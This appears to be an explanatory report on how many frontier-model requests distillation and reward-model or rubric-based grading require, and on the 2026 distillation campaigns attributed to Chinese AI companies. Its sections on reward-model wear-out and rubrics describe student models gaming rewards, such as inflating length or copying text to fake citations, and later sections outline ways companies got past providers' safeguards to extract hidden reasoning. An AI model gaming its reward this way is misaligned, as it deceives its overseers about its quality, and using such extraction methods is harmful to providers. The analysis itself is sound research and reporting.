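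Finding the pairs with the largest differences requires measuring the difference in every pair, so a developer who used a frontier judge for this would still make at least 16,500 requests, not 5,000. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between earlier methods that choose which pairs to send to the judge, which reduces the number of labels, and those that choose among pairs that already have labels, which only saves computing.

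### How does a reward model improve with more comparisons?

Drawing a reliable curve takes more human labels than most researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They kept 10,000 for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

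With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller reward models did little better than chance. Above that number, models of all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that other results at OpenAI contradicted this. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal accuracy on unseen comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of size. If that holds, a developer can make up for some missing judgements by starting from a larger open model.

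Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a newer 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then had each reward model choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true score it could achieve. The gain over an average response followed

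gain ≈ a + b × √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the gain, against 57.1 percent for a straight line. A curve in log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

Growth is this slow because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so they can't identify a response better than the best of those. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses is at most about σ × √(2 log n) better than the average. Ten times as many responses, or judgements, therefore bring much less than ten times the improvement. On the fitted curve, 6,000 comparisons give 41 percent of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and 30,000 give two thirds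 of it.

Aouad and colleagues' fit includes sets of 600 comparisons and shows no sign of Gao and colleagues' 2,000-comparison threshold. Their reward models came from the much newer Qwen3 family, which may need fewer examples to start learning, so 2,000 is probably best read as a rough minimum for older models.

Aouad and colleagues also tested unreliable labels by adding random variation that reversed 33.6 percent of the verdicts. The curve kept its shape, though the fit was slightly worse. A frontier judge's errors, however, are not random. *Olmo 3* reports that in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. More labels from the same judge would repeat this preference for longer responses rather than average it out.

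### Why does a reward model wear out?

A reward model's scores are reliable only for responses like those it learned from. Reinforcement learning also reinforces responses that score highly by mistake. If longer responses were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may score responses higher just for being longer, and the student will write longer and longer answers. Gao and colleagues saw this happen in other experiments. Some of Lee and colleagues' students ended their summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly for a similar reason.

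Gao and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the reward model's score with the true one as training went on. The reward model's score continued to rise, while the true score rose, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from where they started. The constant α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. Aouad and colleagues add that the divergence a student can safely reach grows only with log M. In their idealised model, ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by about 2.3, whatever its previous size. They also cite earlier research that found the same rise and fall in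 students trained with DPO, so doing without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

The remedy is to stop, collect new judgements on what the student now writes, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out the benefit of dividing the same distance d into k stages with a fresh reward model for each:

extra true score = β × d × log k

At the distance where the true score from a single reward model peaks, two stages would give 1.69 times that score and four stages 2.39 times. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it and expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

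If each stage needs about as many judgements as the first, the request rule gains a factor:

requests = stages × prompts × judgements per prompt

Four stages of 50,000 judgements would take 200,000 requests. On Aouad and colleagues' curve, the gain over a set of 600 comparisons would be only about 27 percent larger with a single set of 200,000 than with one of 50,000. The two studies used different models and methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that new judgements help more when they are about the student's current responses.

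A Google DeepMind experiment supports this. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the student continually as new labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on a fixed set of 200,000. The method also used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to help choose which responses to compare, so fresh labels account for only part of the tenfold reduction. By extrapolation, the team expects a million labels to match a billion.

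Developers can also replace some of the later judgements with those of a small open judge. Cui and colleagues trained one, UltraCM, on GPT-4's 255,864 critiques, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as UltraRM. GPT-4 rated UltraCM's own critiques 5.92 out of 7 on average, against 6.17 for ChatGPT's and 5.03 for those of Llama 2's ordinary chat version. UltraCM can comment on new responses without further frontier requests, but it was weakest on programming. Its errors are also fixed, like a reward model's, so a student that trained against it for long enough would presumably learn to exploit them too.

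## How many calls does a live frontier grader make during reinforcement learning?

A developer can have the frontier model score the student's attempts during training instead of storing judgements. Each score is for the student's current output, so they don't go out of date the way a reward model's scores do, but the developer can't reuse them.

In each training update, the student generates several attempts at every prompt in a batch, and the grader scores them all. The training software then compares the attempts at the same prompt and changes the student once. The next update uses new attempts from the changed student, so the grader has to score those too.

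### What goes into the count?

Four numbers determine how many gradings a run takes:

gradings = updates × prompts per update × attempts per prompt × gradings per attempt

For example, a run with 1,000 updates, 256 prompts per update and 8 attempts at each prompt produces about 2.05 million attempts. If the grader scores each attempt with one call, it makes about 2.05 million calls. If it checks ten criteria per attempt in separate calls, it makes about 20.5 million.

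The cost depends just as much on how much text the grader reads. The table uses the earlier price of $2 per million tokens and ignores discounts for repeated text.

| What the grader reads | Tokens per grading | One score per attempt | Ten criteria, one request each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question and a short answer | 3,000 | $12,000 | $123,000 |
| The record of an agent run | 50,000 | $205,000 | $2.05 million |

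The grader also has to score attempts as fast as the student produces them. Each update in the example needs scores for 2,048 attempts, and the developer can't complete it until they arrive. Suppose an update takes ten minutes and the grader takes 30 seconds to reply. If attempts finish at a steady rate, the developer needs about 100 requests in progress at any moment (2,048 × 30 ÷ 600), or about 1,000 if each attempt is graded on ten criteria in separate requests. If the attempts all finish together, the grader receives all 2,048 at once and training waits for the slowest reply.

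Software can check many mathematics and programming answers, so only the remaining prompts need a grader. If software could check three quarters of the prompts in the example, the number of gradings would fall to about 512,000. Developers may still want a grader for some checkable tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a right-or-wrong reward ignores the quality of the reasoning. It describes one project that used software checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone.

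### What have published runs used?

Two open projects report enough detail to fill in the formula. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model on questions in medicine and science. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. Both projects used small proprietary OpenAI models as graders.

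| | Gunjal and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Updates | 300 | 4,000 |
| Prompts per update | 96 | 32 |
| Attempts per prompt | 16 | 8 |
| Attempts in total | 460,800 | 1,024,000 |
| Criteria per prompt | 7.5 on average | Roughly 5 to 10 |
| Gradings, one per criterion | 3.5 million | 5 to 10 million |

Two of these entries are estimates. Gunjal and colleagues give a batch size of 96 without saying whether it counts prompts or attempts. If it counts attempts, the run made only 28,800 attempts on 1,800 prompts, which would leave most of the set of about 20,000 prompts unused. Shao and colleagues asked for at least five essential criteria in each initial rubric and kept up to five more that changed during training.

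Gunjal and colleagues also tried putting the whole rubric in one request and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better than scoring each criterion separately and adding the results with fixed weights, and it took 460,800 gradings instead of 3.5 million. A grader given only the question and the attempt, without a rubric, also took one request per attempt. Compared with that grader, the single score with a rubric raised results by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and by 7 percent on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could favour student models trained on its scores. This is less of a concern for GPQA because it is multiple choice.

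Shao and colleagues scored the criteria one at a time. They also had GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, read the eight attempts at each prompt and propose new criteria, which added 128,000 requests over the run. For each claim with a citation, the grader also judged whether the cited text supported the claim and whether it was relevant. If each report contained 20 such claims and each judgement took its own request, one update would need about 10,000 citation requests on top of about 2,500 for the criteria.

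Those calls slowed training so much that the team switched citation grading off after 650 updates, then switched it back on for the last 650 because citations had got worse. When the team split one run into versions with and without citation grading, the two performed about equally well.

The run took 70 days on 16 chips, or about 25 minutes per update. Adding chips didn't speed it up, because limits on outside services restricted how fast the student could produce attempts. These services included search tools, which the student could call up to ten times per attempt, so the grader may not have been the bottleneck. At ten criteria per attempt, the grader averaged fewer than two scores per second.

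The student improved more before reinforcement learning than during it, and with far fewer frontier outputs. Shao and colleagues first trained it on about 16,000 agent runs, most of them by GPT-5, which raised its average score on four tests of long research answers by 22 points, from 31.9 to 53.9 percent. These runs made about 57,000 tool calls. If each tool call and each final answer took one request, the runs took about 73,000 requests, not counting discarded runs. Reinforcement learning then took millions of requests and raised the average by about 12 points to 65.6 percent, slightly above the 64.9 percent of OpenAI's Deep Research product.

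### Can a developer ask for the rubric only once?

A rubric separates deciding what a good answer contains from checking each attempt. One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' science set concerns whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The answer must identify ethanol, should explain why by comparing the two liquids' polarity, and loses credit for treating the acid as an ionic compound. Checking an answer against these criteria takes much less knowledge of chemistry than writing them.

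The two kinds of work also differ in how many requests they need:

rubric requests = number of different prompts

Longer training and more attempts raise the number of gradings but not the number of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' medical set has 20,166 prompts, so GPT-4o wrote about 20,000 rubrics, one for every 23 gradings in the single-score run.

Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the rubrics contributed by training students on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench and testing them on 1,000 others. The scores are percentages.

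| What the grader received besides the question and the attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8 |

About 3,500 rubrics therefore added between 8 and 12 points without any additional grading. In the main experiments, rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was correct and concise. Shao and colleagues found the same for research reports. Their student averaged 54.7 percent before training, 54.8 after 500 updates with a general rubric, and 56.7 with rubrics written from the results of a web or paper search.

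Giving the rubric writer a reference answer mattered more than which model wrote the rubric. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, students trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 34.2 percent when GPT-4o was the writer and 31.9 percent when a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model was. Students trained on rubrics by OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32.4 percent when it had no reference answers and 35.9 percent when it did. A developer without reference answers could request one from a frontier model for each prompt, which would double the requests to about 40,000 for a set of 20,000 prompts.

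A student can learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without writing a better answer. Shao and colleagues give the example of a student that copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look accurate. To prevent this, they added criteria during training, including penalties for bad habits that GPT-4.1 identified in the student's latest attempts. Removing these additions lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. The additions took 128,000 requests, while the team needed only about 5,000 to write starting rubrics for its own prompts. The other 4,000 or so prompts came with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' collection.

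### How well does a local grader do?

A developer with stored rubrics can grade the attempts with an open model on its own machines, so training requires no further frontier requests. Gunjal and colleagues trained students with four graders, with and without rubrics. The table gives the students' scores on medical questions, in percent.

| Grader | With rubrics | Without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
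| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7 | 22.0 |

With rubrics, the smallest grader came within about a point of GPT-4o-mini with rubrics and did better than GPT-4o-mini without them. It also beat the two larger Qwen models, probably by chance, so gaps of a point or two in this table don't mean much. Rubrics helped the smallest model most clearly, by almost 5 points.

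A separate test on about 3,000 pairs of medical answers supports this. In each pair, doctors had approved one answer, and the other was a copy that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped graders of every size score the better answer higher, and helped small graders most.

Shao and colleagues also replaced both of their OpenAI models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from. After 1,000 updates, the student averaged 58.3 percent, against 59.6 with the OpenAI graders and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The student therefore made about three quarters of the gain without a proprietary model. The team did not repeat the comparison over the full 4,000 updates, so it's unclear whether the 1.3-point gap would have widened.

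A model can usefully grade a student that started out as its equal because grading is the easier task. The grader only has to judge whether a finished report meets a written criterion, while the student has to find the material and write the report. Shao and colleagues add that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini are themselves poor at this kind of research, so the student's gains can't have come from copying a better researcher.

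These comparisons don't cover the most capable graders. Both projects compared open models with small proprietary ones, and both graded answers of at most a few pages. Judging whether a codebase has been translated correctly, CNAS's example, is much harder, and a local grader might miss errors that the strongest models would catch. No public experiment has compared local graders with the strongest models on such a task with everything else held equal.

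### Do developers use the strongest models as graders?

Ben Thompson and Nathan Lambert disagreed about this in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation had become a bigger advantage over the past year because reinforcement learning now matters more to a model's performance. He wrote that instead of building training environments from scratch, Chinese developers "can simply use frontier labs models as teachers". An environment consists of a task, whatever the model needs to attempt it, and a way to score the result.

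In reply to Thompson, Lambert called the strongest models too expensive and too messy to use as graders. He expanded on this in the podcast *Open models recap* with his co-host, Florian Brand. Large runs contain millions of attempts, and he recalled 20 to 40 million for the final run of the American company Thinking Machines. He said grading them all through a paid service would be "insanely expensive" and probably too slow, and the developer's own grader might do just as well. Brand added that the ideal grader runs on the same chips as the training or very close to them.

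Lambert's claim about cost can be checked with the count. Stratechery lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models on sale at the time, at $5 per million input tokens. If each attempt were a 50,000-token agent run, reading it once would cost 25 cents, and reading 20 to 40 million of them would cost $5 million to $10 million. With 3,000-token attempts, the total would be $300,000 to $600,000. If the grader also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each score, the added cost would be $600,000 to $1.2 million at Sol's output price of $30 per million.

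These costs are large but not prohibitive compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS gave as the cost of training a commercial model twice. Lambert's argument is stronger if the grader scores each criterion separately, since ten criteria would bring the cost for long agent runs to between $50 million and $100 million before discounts. A single pass over those runs would also send the grader 1 to 2 trillion tokens, more than the 150 to 400 billion that Interconnects estimated for the exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026.

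The better argument against live grading by the strongest models is that it adds little for the money. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, only 1.3 of the 5.7 points gained in the first 1,000 updates depended on a proprietary grader. A stronger grader might make a bigger difference on harder tasks, but a developer could instead spend the same money on more tasks or better rubrics.

Lambert's reply mostly doesn't affect Thompson's point about environments. A frontier model can write a task, test or rubric once, and the developer can then use it for thousands of attempts. Even the tens of thousands of tasks that Anthropic reported as one aim of the campaigns would take far fewer requests than grading does. But "simply" understates the difficulty. Lambert and Brand describe how hard it is to produce problems that current models can't solve and that can't be solved by exploiting the scoring.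 A frontier model can help produce them, but the developer still has to find out which ones work.

Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, some of them for rubric-based grading. If all of them were used for live grading, they would cover about 73 of the 1,000 updates in the illustrative run, or about 7 if the grader scored ten criteria separately. The same number of requests would be enough to write rubrics for 150,000 prompts, more than seven times as many as in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set. In Interconnects, Lambert calls a live grading run extremely unlikely, partly because the requests came from many different places. He thinks DeepSeek may have used the outputs to start off an internal model or for a small training experiment. A small experiment would be consistent with the count, since 150,000 gradings would cover about a third of Gunjal and colleagues' single-score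 run.

Writers disagree about whether distillation matters more or less than before partly because they count different things. Thompson also mentions that Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models to solve the "cold start problem", which is that a student must succeed at some tasks before reinforcement learning has anything to reinforce. That help comes before reinforcement learning, mainly through SFT, and Lambert agrees that distillation is useful at that stage. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on only 5 percent of their agent runs, about 800, before reinforcement learning did better than one trained on none, and a student trained on all the runs did better still. A growing role for reinforcement learning can therefore make a small set of frontier outputs more valuable while reducing their share of the final performance.

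### Could the teacher grade every word?

A score gives the student one number for a whole attempt, however long it is. On-policy distillation gives it a number for every token. In this method, as the RLHF Book explains, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token in it. If q(w) is the student's probability for a token w that it wrote and p(w) is the teacher's probability for the same token in the same place, training reduces the average of

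log[q(w)/p(w)]

over everything the student writes. If both models give the token a probability of 60 percent, the term is zero. If the student gives it 60 percent and the teacher only 1 percent, the term is about 4.1, so training pushes the student away from that choice at exactly the point where it went wrong. A 10,000-token attempt provides 10,000 such signals.

Like strict distillation, the method needs probabilities that proprietary services rarely reveal, in this case the teacher's probabilities for words the student wrote. Services that return probabilities usually do so only for their own output and a few likely alternatives. A developer could in principle estimate the missing probabilities by repeatedly asking the teacher to continue the student's text from each token. At 100 samples per token, a single 10,000-token attempt would take a million requests, and the estimates would still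 be rough. The 2,048 attempts in one update of the illustrative run would take about 2 billion requests.

Developers therefore use on-policy distillation mainly with teachers they run themselves, which may be open models or specialised versions of their own. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists it among the forms of distillation in current frontier recipes, and RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* cites Nemotron-Cascade 2, which uses it across several subjects. Lambert notes that the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 instead trains specialist models by reinforcement learning and combines their skills through SFT on their reasoning traces. When a developer runs the teacher on its own machines, neither approach requires calls to a proprietary service.

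## What volumes have the reported distillation campaigns involved?

Developers who train on a rival's outputs in breach of its terms do not publish how many they collected. Nearly all the public figures come from the American companies whose models were distilled. These companies want governments to act against distillation, and no outsider has published a check of their counts. The counts could also be too low, since each company counts only the requests it can trace to a developer, sees only the traffic on its own service, and may not detect every campaign.

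### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges from three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Moonshot's requests covered coding, agentic work, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Some of DeepSeek's asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic traced the traffic through network addresses, infrastructure details and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

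Two other American companies made similar accusations that month. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract reasoning traces, according to CNAS, but did not name the developer behind it. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, but Just Security's account of the disclosure gives no volume.

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. Kundu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that the letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic published much larger counts for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and added Z.AI (which it calls Zhipu) and the phone maker Xiaomi.

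OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI found related prompts from more than 15,000 users. It attributed only a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot and did not know whether the rest belonged to the same operation.

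The table lists the counts published in 2026. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Accused company | Accuser and month | Period | Requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | — | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February | — | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | — | Over 150,000 | As above |
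| Not named | Google, February | — | Over 100,000 | — |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
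| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | — |
| Z.AI | Anthropic, September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Moonshot, in part | OpenAI, September | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap between 1 May and 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The letter's 28.8 million exchanges average 640,000 a day. Even if all of them fell within the overlap, Alibaba would have had to make at least 122 million more over the following eight weeks, about 2.2 million a day, to reach 151 million. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so this rate is possible. Alternatively, Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it sent the letter.

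Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. DeepSeek's traffic changed most. At its July rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek would have needed about four hours to make the 150,000 that Anthropic reported in February. Better detection probably explains some of the increase, and the counts cover periods of different lengths, so the ratio of the two totals is only a rough guide to how fast distillation grew.

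The US government has published less precise figures. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies list the models each company allegedly used, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but give no request count for any company.

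### What did the counted exchanges contain?

Anthropic's descriptions show that the companies used many of the 190 million exchanges for something other than training examples.

Some of the traffic came from customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from Kimi users to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. That is about 30,000 a day, compared with an average of 250,000 a day across all the Moonshot traffic Anthropic counted between May and July. If the ten days were typical, forwarded requests made up roughly an eighth of the total. DeepSeek also secretly passed off Claude's answers as its own models' to selected users who had connected those models to coding programs such as Claude Code.

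Forwarding also gave these companies varied, realistic prompts, which Lambert and Libon et al. consider expensive or difficult to build. Xiaomi got such prompts while serving its customers with its own MiMo models, by saving their sessions and sending them to Claude afterwards. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect users' sessions, since most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending.

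The number of exchanges needed for each reasoning trace depends on how a company extracts it. Alibaba used a fixed instruction in every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, so one exchange could supply a complete trace. Moonshot and DeepSeek also used a method that took at least two exchanges. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its full reasoning. These companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another company, which Anthropic does not name, first tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different way of extracting the reasoning. Anthropic rejected most of them, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

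Other exchanges processed text that the developer already had. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in which Z.AI had Claude clean up reasoning traces that Z.AI had captured earlier. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.AI over the same ten days and says that most of them cleaned distilled outputs. Z.AI also had Claude score training data, write tasks and grade another American model's answers to cybersecurity problems. The number of new examples could be far below the number of exchanges, as with *s1*, where grading and sorting took more than two thirds of the requests.

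The volumes are also uncertain because several companies used the same resellers, which makes requests hard to attribute. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba also used. In February, it described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' traffic. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training software, and the agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary programming. A provider might count such work as distillation if it came through the same accounts.

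The counts also leave out data that companies obtained indirectly. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations itself. Anthropic gives no volumes for either case. Much of this traffic would look like ordinary use to the provider.

OpenAI counted 16,000 requests to extract reasoning, but it says they were "not necessarily successful" and has not published a success rate.

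### How many tokens is that?

The next table applies Lambert's assumption from Interconnects, 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, to all the counts. The last column instead assumes 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the rate used earlier for agent runs.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each | New text at 1,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | Over 16 million | 150–400 billion | 16 billion |
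| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 151 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 23 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 12 billion |
| Z.AI, 17 days | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Google's unnamed campaign | 100,000 | 1–2.5 billion | 0.1 billion |
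| OpenAI's two days in July | 16,000 | 0.16–0.4 billion | 0.016 billion |

On Lambert's assumption, the February campaigns produced 7 to 20 times as many tokens as Olmo 3's 20-billion-token SFT set, and Alibaba's produced 75 to 190 times as many. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the February total would fall just short of the Olmo 3 set, while Alibaba's would still be more than seven times as large.

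The comparison favours the campaigns because the Olmo 3 figure counts only the data its developers kept. Shen and colleagues made roughly 100 requests for each agent run they kept for their best model. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield about 1.5 million runs, almost six times the 264,000 used to train Nemotron-Terminal. At 32,000 tokens per run, that would be about 48 billion tokens, more than twice the size of Olmo 3's set. This is only an illustration, since Alibaba did not use all its exchanges for agent runs, but even a low yield could have given it a very large training set.

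The smaller campaigns could also matter for a narrow purpose. If each of the 100,000 prompts that Google reported had returned one complete reasoning trace, the developer would have had 100 times as many traces as *s1* used. If only a tenth of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted had worked, they could have supplied enough traces for a small research project.

The agencies' figure of "billions of tokens" looks low next to these estimates, since Alibaba alone would have reached trillions in three months on Lambert's assumption. The agencies published the advisory shortly before Anthropic released its September counts and may have used a cautious minimum. The average exchange may also have held far fewer than 10,000 tokens. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its token counts, which it must have because it charges by the token.

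### How have the accused companies replied?

The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic or journalists. In July, according to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied using distillation to create Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to judge whether his company's models had been used to train it.

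After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and had threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. In these responses, neither the companies nor the ministry disputed a particular count or gave a different one.

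Moonshot's denial contradicts a claim by the NSA, CISA, and FBI that the company extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't settle the matter, because it describes requests that went mostly to Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.AI, which gave up because of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Moonshot may have reached Fable through a service Anthropic could not monitor, such as a cloud provider, or the agencies may have unpublished evidence.

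### Is distillation the core of these companies' development?

The agencies claim that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' model development and not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies put effort into collecting outputs but not how much their models improved. A developer could benefit more from a few million tokens that solve a problem it has been stuck on for months than from billions that teach its model little.

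Some details in the advisory also need explaining. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the original version can't have been trained on outputs from either model. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The agencies may have good evidence for these lists, but readers can't check it.

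CNAS argues that these are capable firms in a very competitive market, and that distilling on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help them. It cites remarks by Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". It also cites a small Epoch AI study in which distillation improved a model's scores on particular tests. CNAS adds that China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so developers there may depend on American models for it.

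Spending on distillation doesn't show that the gain was large, because the cost is low enough that a large company could sensibly pay it for a modest gain. At the average of $2 per million tokens assumed earlier for requests that are mostly input, Alibaba's 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens would cost about $3 million to $8 million. Even at five times that price, they would cost at most $38 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that CNAS gives for training a model. Stolen payment cards and access keys, which Anthropic says the resellers used, would lower the cost further.

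Lambert agreed that the volume reported in February could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. One reason is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computing on generating attempts, which the student model must produce itself. He also thinks the companies' published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning. On this view, a teacher's outputs help with the cold start, but the developer does most of the post-training itself.

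DeepSeek's R1 project gives this view some support. Before R1, its researchers trained a version called R1-Zero from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, with no example traces. It learned to reason, although its output was harder to read than R1's. R1-Zero shows that a developer can train a reasoning model without collecting reasoning traces. But the pretrained model's data included a lot of web text, which by then contained answers written by American models, so R1-Zero may still have benefited from them.

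Lambert also judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and thought they probably came from a small team unknown to most of the company. That was reasonable for the February count, but it no longer describes DeepSeek's use of Claude. The July traffic was 80 times as large, and some of it came from a system that collected reasoning traces from requests by DeepSeek's own customers. Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on the count and still applies.

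Experiments on small models suggest that the starting data can matter more than Lambert's account implies. Shao and colleagues' research agent improved more from training on its teachers' runs than from the reinforcement learning that followed. In Raoof and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning barely helped a student that had not first trained on a teacher's runs. Both projects used students with 8 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than a commercial developer would use. More reinforcement learning would probably account for a larger share of the student's final score, but the student might still have needed the teacher's examples first.

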